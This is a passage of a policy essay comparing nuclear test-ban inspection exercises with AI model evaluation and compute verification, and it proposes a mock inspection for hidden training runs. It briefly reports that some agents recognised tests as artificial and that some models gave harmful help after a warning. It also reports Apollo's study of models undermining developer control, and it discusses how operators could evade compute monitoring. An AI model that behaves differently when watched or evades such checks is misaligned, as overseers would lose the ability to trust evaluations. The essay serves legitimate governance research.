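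Inspections may also matter less to the best-informed countries. The National Research Council judged that if the United States had enough evidence to call for an inspection, it would probably already have enough from its own satellites and other sources to determine whether a nuclear explosion had occurred. That judgment seems too confident for very small events, as the American accusation against China shows. But it suggests that an inspection would be useful to the United States mainly for convincing other governments, and no exercise has tested whether it would convince them.

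### Persuading the holdouts

After Kazakhstan, Tibor Tóth, then the commission's head, hoped that the nine countries whose ratifications were missing would ratify "one by one". Eighteen years later, the number is again nine, because Indonesia, one of the original nine, ratified in 2012 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In 2014, five of the countries whose ratification the treaty needs to take effect had signed but not ratified it. All five took part in the Jordan exercise. A former Iranian diplomat who observed it told Mackby that he was amazed by how mature the inspection system was. None of the five has ratified since. Total ratifications rose from 163 to 179 over the same period, but none of the new ones came from a country whose ratification is required.

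The theory that better inspections win over governments has the most trouble explaining Russia. Russian experts helped write the scenario for the 2014 exercise in Jordan, so they knew as well as anyone what inspectors could do. Russia still withdrew its ratification to mirror the American position, and a successful exercise does not address that motive.

The exercises may have had more influence on participation. The United States stayed away from the Kazakhstan exercise but took a full part in the one in Jordan. In between, the National Research Council recommended that the country support the commission's inspection work, including field exercises. But American specialists had already begun to return in 2009 under a new president, so the change of government probably mattered more than the success of the Kazakhstan exercise.

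American opponents of the treaty were not persuaded by a scientific panel's technical reassurance. On 10 April 2012, eleven days after the National Research Council published its study, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, invited three defence experts to discuss it. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) took up broader strategic questions as well as technical ones. A better inspection system can address doubts about detecting tests, but it has little bearing on the view that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons.

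### Lawful but never used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, shows what might happen if the test ban took effect. Governments rehearsed its inspections while they were still negotiating it. From the late 1980s, several held trial inspections at their own chemical plants, and Britain practised surprise inspections at its own military sites.

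These trials differed from the commission's exercises in two useful ways. The sites were real, so the people there had commercial and military secrets to protect. The negotiators had also not yet finished the text, so they could change the rules based on what they learned, whereas the commission can use its exercises to improve the manual but not to change the treaty. The British trials helped to develop managed access, which the test ban's negotiators later adopted.

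The chemical convention allows any member state to request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. This is much easier to launch than a test ban inspection, which needs 30 votes in favour. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council (31 governments) vote to stop it within 12 hours.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, has only rehearsed them, though governments have had reasons to ask. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury to try to kill a former spy. Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples in Salisbury but did not request an inspection in Russia. The United States has publicly accused several member states of breaking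 the convention and has not requested an inspection either.

Their caution is understandable. A government that asks for an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, and it risks retaliation. The accused state can keep inspectors off the site for more than four days after they arrive, which may be long enough to move the evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. These worries would apply to the test ban too, though the underground cavity left by a nuclear explosion is much harder to remove than a stock of chemicals.

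A legal right to inspect therefore does not guarantee that anyone will use it. If the test ban entered into force tomorrow, its inspectors might still spend decades on exercises. This weakens the argument that the missing ratifications are the only obstacle to real inspections.

But having a mandate has given the OPCW advantages that the commission lacks. The chemical convention also requires routine inspections of declared sites, and the OPCW has carried out thousands of them with permanent staff. Its inspectors regularly enter real facilities and deal with officials who have something to protect. When Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, inspectors reached Damascus four days after the OPCW's council approved the mission. They had not rehearsed that operation, but they were already employed and used to working together.

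The test ban treaty provides for no routine inspections and no standing inspectorate. If the treaty entered into force, the commission's successor would have the right to act on a request for an inspection, and members would have to let inspectors in. Exercises would still be the inspectors' main source of experience, and weaknesses in those exercises would matter more because a real accusation could depend on that training.

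The most obvious problem with lacking a mandate, for now, is that a government that suspects a nuclear test has no inspectors to send. The commission also depends on willing hosts, and has struggled to pay for full exercises more than once a decade. But the exercises may not have to be artificial just because the treaty is not in force. The chemical trials used real secrets because governments volunteered their own sites.

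Nuclear powers have gone further than that once, in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites in Nevada and Semipalatinsk. They wanted to settle how to check a still unratified 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. Both countries ratified it in 1990. The visits depended on invitations, as the commission's exercises do, but the scientists measured real explosions at sites that held real secrets.

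## What AI evaluators are allowed to examine today

AI evaluators are public institutes and independent organisations that test AI systems for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and they too depend mostly on invitations. Several governments' institutes have tested models together, much as the test ban commission tried out one technique at a time. In autumn 2026 two American companies went further and let independent evaluators work inside their offices.

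### A network of government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its membership has not changed, and China does not belong to it. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

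The founding *Mission Statement* of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes aligning research, testing and guidance. The network has no treaty behind it, no inspectors and no right of entry. Its members also consider their national interests. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

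### Three joint tests

The network has published the results of three joint testing exercises. The third had two separate strands.

| Results | Models | Who ran the tests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain, Singapore | School mathematics, reading, 14 languages |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore, with parts repeated by Japan and Australia | Safeguards in ten languages |
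| July 2025 | Two unnamed models | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Fraud and leaks of private information |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Britain, the EU and Australia | Hacking puzzles |

The first exercise shows the most about differences between testers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how three institutes gave the same model the same set of school mathematics problems. Singapore scored it at 89.9 per cent, Britain at 94.8 and the United States at 96.4. After sharing their code and reading each other's logs, the institutes found that they had used different software to pick the final answer out of the model's text and had set different limits on how long the model could reason. With those differences removed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. If a regulation had set a pass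 mark of 90 per cent, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries because of how each institute ran the test.

The institutes could not settle a second disagreement by debugging. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the British score was 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. The Americans had spent more effort on their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. None of the three scores is wrong, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would get and the American one is closer to what the model can do. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities need to know what the model can do, because an institute that does not try hard enough to draw out those abilities can declare a capable model harmless.

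The members knew that some of these tests would be easy for the model, and chose them to learn how to work together. The exercise therefore resembles the test ban commission's 2005 trial of its instruments on known geology in Australia.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports on the second exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, some of which tried to get help with crimes or get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades. The model and the human checkers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Often an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help, and the automated grader accepted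 it.

Human graders also apply their own country's law. The Canadian institute, which judged the Cantonese answers, found that a question meant to test respect for copyright did not do so, because T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright in Canada.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. The United States was not among the nine participants. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents used simulated tools, so no real money moved and no real password leaked. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a single model's score has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, and many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

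Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One made up a false identity for an American social security application, as asked, and remarked that the "exercise" showed how to simulate the process. In the English-language tests, graders found at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. Surrogate inspectors also know they are in an exercise, but those exercises test the inspectors' competence. AI evaluators want to learn how the inspected model behaves, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

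In the hacking strand, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office first ran identical tests to check that their set-ups matched. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office took part. Each institute then changed some of the settings. The choice of puzzles affected the scores far more than the instructions or the tools did. In the analysis, more randomness in the answers made model E perform worse, but the list of key findings names model F, probably by mistake. Faults in the testing environment also turned up in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so the testers may have been to blame for some of the failures.

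In all these tests, evaluators sent text to a model and studied what it wrote or did. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning that their developers had published the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download and run such a model, so the institutes needed no host that could withdraw, as Sri Lanka did. They did not inspect any buildings, training code or records of how the developers had made the models.

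Since then the network has turned to guidance. Its first document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that software can grade. It leaves out deliberate attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. At their meeting in Seoul in 2026 the members agreed to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

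### Inside the companies

Independent evaluators have had closer contact with developers. METR, an American nonprofit, has assessed models since 2023 and takes no payment for it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of its assessments as partnerships with the developer. The assessments without company involvement, all from 2025, covered only models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could test these models without an invitation because their weights were public.

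Outside evaluators who partnered with AI companies used to examine models that were nearly finished. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses a great deal, since a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. How dangerous a model is also depends on the company's own monitoring, which no test of the model can measure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already gone a little further by giving outside testers early versions of its models. For o3, they received both early versions and release candidates, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

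Evaluators' access deepened quickly in 2026. To review a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). In a pilot in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

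In September several companies promised to let evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that their rights on internal systems are close to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

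Anthropic's reasoning is similar to the reasoning behind managed access. The company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that evidence and publish conclusions based on it. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

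| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad for METR, narrower for other evaluators such as SecureBio and Accenture | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to wait |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

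Two of the OpenAI projects are examples of evaluations with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the company's control over them or their successors. They will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

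Critics noticed the difference between the two companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Both arrangements are weak because they are voluntary, which lets the company decide how long evaluators stay.

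### What METR could publish

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company can hold back. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

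METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. This right is wider than the "narrow" redactions in the October terms, but older terms may have applied, since the work began two months before Anthropic announced the October ones.

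METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right at OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A test ban inspection report would also describe the inspectors' access, but governments could act on it, whereas METR's readers can only decide how much to trust METR.

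Still, the access led METR to a disagreement with Anthropic that outsiders could not have reached alone. After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

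Any institute can repeat a joint test on an open-weight model and find another's mistake, as the three institutes did in 2024. METR's embedded assessment gave it access inside Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can repeat that work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

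### What governments can ask for

Government access in the United States began with a voluntary arrangement in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's institute test major new models before and after release. Both companies have since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge gives government inspectors no right of entry. Britain founded its institute in 2023 without legal power to demand a model, so the institute has relied on companies' agreement.

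Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including a description of how they trained the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it suspects a risk to the Union as a whole. It can request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

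The power to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU AI Act is the nearest thing in AI to the test ban's right of inspection, and it does not depend on 44 states ratifying a treaty. It applies to developers that put models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use elsewhere. The Act's provisions on these evaluations concern models and documents, and do not mention searching the places where companies train the models.

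### Outputs, weights, records and sites

The largest gap is access to computing sites. METR saw figures on Anthropic's computing power, but those figures came from the company. A developer could train a model in a data centre unknown to evaluators, and they could not rule that out by studying the models it chose to show them.

| | What evaluators can examine | What usually stays closed |
|---|---|---|
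| Model outputs | Answers from any public model, and from internal models when a company agrees | Internal models of companies that have not agreed |
| Weights | The full weights of open-weight models | The weights of closed models, which evaluators normally use through the company's systems |
| Training records | Selected internal data during embedded work, and documents that the EU requests | Records outside the agreed scope, and much of the evidence behind published findings |
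| Computing sites | The company's own figures on computing power | The data centres themselves, and any site the company has not disclosed |

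## Whether AI evaluators could rehearse an intrusive inspection

No international agreement on AI gives inspectors the right to enter a data centre. Researchers have nevertheless drafted detailed proposals for checking such agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, one of which lists up to a hundred separate measures. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing.)

### What inspectors would check

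Several proposals would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. The limit is a proxy for danger. As Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rules should ideally ban dangerous AI itself, but people understand the dangers too poorly for such a ban to work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement on this basis, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and track chips to make sure nobody exceeded the limit.

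*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four questions. The table adds what inspectors might examine and who does something similar today.

| Question | What inspectors might examine | Who does something similar today |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer make its declared models as it says? | Training records, code and data | Engineers building pilot systems that repeat part of the work |
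| Do the declared models have the required properties? | The models' behaviour in tests | AI evaluators, by invitation |
| Does the declared work account for all the computing at known sites? | Chip counts, power use, network traffic | Researchers, on a few chips |
| Is anyone hiding a data centre? | Chip sales, satellite images, reports from insiders | Intelligence agencies |

AI evaluators therefore have experience with only one of these four questions. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to answer all four, and think staff interviews and whistleblower protection could begin with little preparation. They expect that a cheater could evade the technical methods until researchers make much more progress.

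Counting chips is the simplest task. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes physical inspection as "currently deployable", but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A more demanding audit would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and a constant watch for deception. The researchers who defined that level called it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

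Counting a site's chips shows its computing capacity but not how that capacity has been used. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, even though the same chips do both.

Checking which model a company has deployed is a separate problem, because a company could show evaluators one model and serve another. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a cryptographic method for a company to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proof multiplies the computing needed by 70 to 95. Proving every answer would be prohibitively expensive, but proving one randomly chosen answer in a thousand would add only 7 to 10 per cent to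 the computing needed.

### Crisis games and a testbed

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run several exercises in which participants discuss an AI scenario around a table. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three RAND sessions about FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals use for cyberattacks. In the second round, the organisers introduced an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards, so governments could no longer contain the problem by pressuring one company. Participants argued about when the attacks amounted to a national crisis and how a government could act against a developer it had funded. RAND also ran four simulated meetings of senior American officials who had to recommend a response to an AI emergency.

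Nobody in these games examined a chip, a log or a model. The games rehearse how governments decide what to do, which the test ban exercises leave out.

A European project comes closer to a mock inspection. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial inside a government-funded research institute, which agreed to let Lucid, a startup, install monitoring equipment on a working computer cluster. The first set-up covers two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. Lucid will try to verify claims about where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded.

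The institute also provides the red team, a group that attacks the system to expose its weaknesses. It sets the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. Both sides agreed before testing to publish the results, including failures. This arrangement is better than that of the test ban commission, whose staff help to run the exercises, supply some of the inspectors and declare the exercises successful. Lucid has yet to publish results. It acknowledges that 16 chips are far from a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000 chips, and that the system cannot check chips the operator has not declared.

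Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a related pilot in which an engineering firm is building a system to record a cluster's network traffic and rerun some of the cluster's computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. If the rerun does not match the record, the operator's account is wrong.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that measured the electric current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training or doing inference. Kimpson taught a program to recognise the current drawn by permitted work, then hid training among inference 188 times. The program detected every case, with a median delay of three seconds. This supports a detection rate of at least 98 per cent for that kind of concealment, by the same arithmetic as for the Jordan exercise.

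The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if 10,000 chips each had a monitor that erred this often, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the signals, for example by ignoring an alarm unless many chips raised one at the same time. That should be feasible, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once.

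### How long a forbidden run would take

Suppose an agreement caps each training run at 10^26 operations. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, a run at the cap takes 10,000 chips 10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes 12 days.

The speed is an assumption. Chips differ and never sustain their full rated speed, so the table includes a slower and a faster case. The slower case is roughly an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak.

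| Useful operations per chip per second | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^15 | 116 days | 12 days |
| 2 × 10^15 | 58 days | 6 days |

At the slower speed, Lucid's 16 chips would need almost 500 years.

The test ban treaty lets up to nine days pass between a request and the start of an inspection. That would be quick enough at the smaller site. At the larger one, inspectors on the same timetable would probably arrive after the training run had ended, because someone must first notice the run and persuade other governments to act. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that finding a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". A cap on computation therefore needs monitoring equipment in place before any suspicion arises,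 and inspectors to investigate what it detects.

The run should leave many records behind.

| Record | What a run of 10^26 operations should leave | What could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meters | About 42 gigawatt-hours, if each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts | Inference at full load |
| Scheduling logs | One job holding thousands of chips for days or months | A large scientific simulation |
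| Traffic between chips | Heavy, regular exchanges as the chips combine their results | Other jobs spread over many chips |
| Storage | Saved copies of the half-trained model, about 700 over 116 days at one every four hours | Smaller permitted experiments |
| Business records | Payments for data and chips, engineers' working time | Ordinary product development |

Both sites use the same amount of electricity, because one runs ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time. Each uses about as much as 4,000 American homes do in a year.

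Unlike xenon-133, which decays at a rate the inspected state cannot change, computer records last until somebody deletes them, which may take minutes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends that chips produce secure receipts for the work they do and that cloud companies keep logs linked to customers' verified identities. Inspectors could compare the receipts and logs with what they find on site.

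They could also compare a site's declared work with its total capacity. At the middle speed, 10,000 chips can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations a year, so a forbidden run would take up nearly a third of the site's capacity. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take up only 3 per cent. Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent, but an error of that size over a year at the larger site would equal three forbidden runs. A forbidden run is therefore easiest to miss in the accounts of the biggest data centres, which can also complete it fastest.

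### A worked exercise

An exercise could use an invented agreement with this cap, but it should not plant a full-sized violation. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million, almost three times as much as the Jordan exercise. It would also produce the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent.

The organisers could divide the cap by a thousand. A run of 10^23 operations would take 28 hours on 1,000 chips and cost about $56,000. If it used only a tenth of the chips' time, it would last 12 days and fit into a two-week exercise.

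The host could be a research institute or a company with a cluster of about 1,000 chips. Its own engineers and lawyers would play the inspected party, because they know the site and have real secrets to protect. AI evaluators would play the inspectors, together with specialists in chips and networks. A few of the host's administrators would work for the control team, and a separate group would judge everybody's performance. The exercise might go as follows:

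1. The host declares how many chips it has and what work they will do. The inspectors record examples of that work as a reference.
2. The control team tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the team starts an undeclared training run among the declared work. The inspectors and most of the host's staff do not know the result.
3. The control team gives the inspectors a reason for suspicion, such as a power reading above the declared level, whether or not there is a hidden run.
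4. The inspectors arrive within 48 hours. They count chips, check serial numbers against the declaration and ask the host to preserve its logs.
5. The two sides negotiate access. The host may withhold customers' data and its models' weights, but it must offer another way to answer the inspectors' questions.
6. The inspectors choose samples of the declared work at random and repeat them on a machine that both sides trust.
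7. They write a factual report, and a panel of officials who do not know the result of the coin toss decides whether the host broke the agreement.

Tossing a coin to decide whether to stage a violation lets the organisers measure false accusations as well as missed violations. The control team should give hints only if the search breaks down, and should record each hint.

The main advantage of an AI rehearsal over the Jordan exercise is that the violation would be real. In Jordan the control team had to supply the xenon, whereas a small training run would itself use electricity and storage and appear in logs.

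A rehearsal is also cheap to repeat. Fifty-nine hidden runs, one after another, would take about ten weeks of machine time and cost $3.3 million. If the inspectors found them all, that would support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent under those conditions. Most of these trials could omit the negotiation and the panel, which the organisers might stage once or twice.

The result would apply only to a run of that size on that cluster. A run a thousand times larger leaves more evidence, but it may be only a small part of the activity at a much larger site. Equipment that two technicians can install on a few racks may also be unmanageable across a hundred thousand chips.

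### Testing the analogy with nuclear inspections

The test ban exercises started with a treaty that defines a violation. States may dispute very small explosions, but the rule has been the same since 1996. AI has no comparable rule. The White House Accord is one page long, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord's six signatories face no stated consequences for ignoring it. Even if governments agreed on a cap on training computation, Baker and colleagues caution that somebody would still have to show that it reduced the danger. The cap would also become outdated. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a permitted run after three years could achieve what had taken eight times the cap when governments signed. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer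 when they answer, without a new training run.

The comparison with nuclear testing works better for physical traces. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that governments can detect large-scale AI development because it needs so many chips in large buildings. But no record listed above identifies a forbidden run as clearly as fresh fission products in once-molten rock identify a nuclear explosion, and no worldwide network would detect a hidden data centre the way seismometers detect a tremor. Some of the most practical designs don't address hidden data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world, but excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

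Protecting secrets is harder than at a test site. An inspector who glimpses a shrouded missile takes away an impression of it. An inspector who copies a model's weights takes away the model. Managed access would have to work through machines as well as negotiators. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines one design, in which the confidential data stay on site and checkers examine random samples from records that the operator committed to earlier. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants to halt dangerous AI development.)

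Daley warns that as methods of analysis improve, harmless-looking data about power use or chip failures reveal more about a laboratory's plans, so the inspected side restricts the data. The other side is then less certain and demands more access, which makes spying easier. He recommends testing how much each method reveals. The worked exercise could do this by giving everything the inspectors took home to a second team, which would try to reconstruct the host's secrets. The test would be worthless if the host's model and customers were invented, just as Kazakhstan had nothing at stake when the inspectors were tactful about Arcania's secrets.

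Finding a host should be possible, since an institute has already accepted Lucid's equipment and two AI companies have given evaluators desks. A commercial data centre would also need its customers' consent. But a host that volunteers is probably not hiding anything, and the agreements under discussion matter most between the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, explores how the two countries might develop methods that both trust. The newsletter AI Safety China reports that a Chinese scholar has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, while calling a sweeping agreement between the two countries unrealistic. In parallel exercises, each country would search its own data centre and the two would compare results, so both could practise without admitting the other's inspectors.

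AI has no pool of trained inspectors like the test ban commission's 140. The evaluators now working inside AI companies specialise in testing models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), on the launch of an organisation that promotes independent AI audits, lists finding enough qualified auditors as one of the difficulties.

Governments may not want independent evaluators as inspectors anyway. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 inspection and monitoring arrangements in past arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two countries, the countries inspected each other. The United States and China would probably do the same under any agreement between them, with officials as the inspectors. Evaluators might be more useful in designing the trials, planting the runs and training the officials, much as nuclear weapons scientists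 wrote the scenario for the Jordan exercise.

### Reasons to start now

Negotiators can use the results of an early exercise to decide what an agreement should say, as they did with Britain's trial inspections during the chemical weapons talks. Daley cites another precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing monitoring methods that negotiators later wrote into the test ban. He doubts there is that much time for AI, and proposes short trials that researchers can revise and repeat.

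Monitoring tools also affect how costly an agreement would be. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and sending inspectors to make sure they stayed off, because nobody could check what the chips were doing. With good monitoring, the data centres could go on serving users.

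The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some people in the industry want that effort. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

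Rehearsals might be useful even without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that inspectors could first use its methods to check that exported chips are where the buyers say they are. This would give them real sites and opponents, which the test ban commission has never had. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly draws on earlier treaties to recommend building an incomplete system early, with the authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly when governments decide to act.

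### Reasons to hold back

The most serious risk is false assurance. In Kimpson's experiment, the program depended on a reference recording of permitted work. If the operator trained a model during that recording, the program could miss later training and report that all was well. An exercise with an honest host would never reveal this weakness, so in the worked exercise the control team should sometimes contaminate the reference recording without telling the inspectors.

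Even a flawless search covers only the building the host has opened. A government could point to 59 successes out of 59 as proof that an agreement was verifiable, while a forbidden run took place at an undeclared site. Lassina Zerbo similarly inferred too much from the Jordan exercise. Organisers can reduce the risk of such claims by stating beforehand which of the four questions their exercise addresses, and by publishing the failures.

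Governments have not agreed on what would count as a violation, so a team could easily rehearse the wrong thing. It might become expert at catching training runs above 10^26 operations, only for governments to ban something else, such as releasing a model before evaluators had tested it. Some of the work would carry over, because any rule on models would require inspectors to know what a given set of chips had done. Lucid and Amodo therefore concentrate on simple claims such as "these chips did only inference". The panel's verdicts and the inspectors' bargaining would carry over less well, since both depend on the specific rule.

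Publishing results could also help cheats. Lucid promises to release its red team's findings, including failures. Daley would keep sensitive methods within a trusted panel and publish only conclusions and margins of uncertainty. For a 16-chip prototype, openness seems right because researchers can repair the faults before any government relies on the system. Once governments use a system to verify a real agreement, Daley's approach makes more sense, although outsiders would then have to trust the panel, as METR's readers have to trust METR.

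An exercise would also take scarce people away from other work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that AI abilities are advancing faster than evaluators can test them. An inspection that proved which model a company was running would be little use if nobody could tell whether the model was dangerous. But a series of small hidden-run trials need not slow model testing much, because the chip and network specialists they require are mostly not the people who test models. A full exercise on the scale of Jordan's, with 40 inspectors, would probably need more qualified evaluators than the field can spare.
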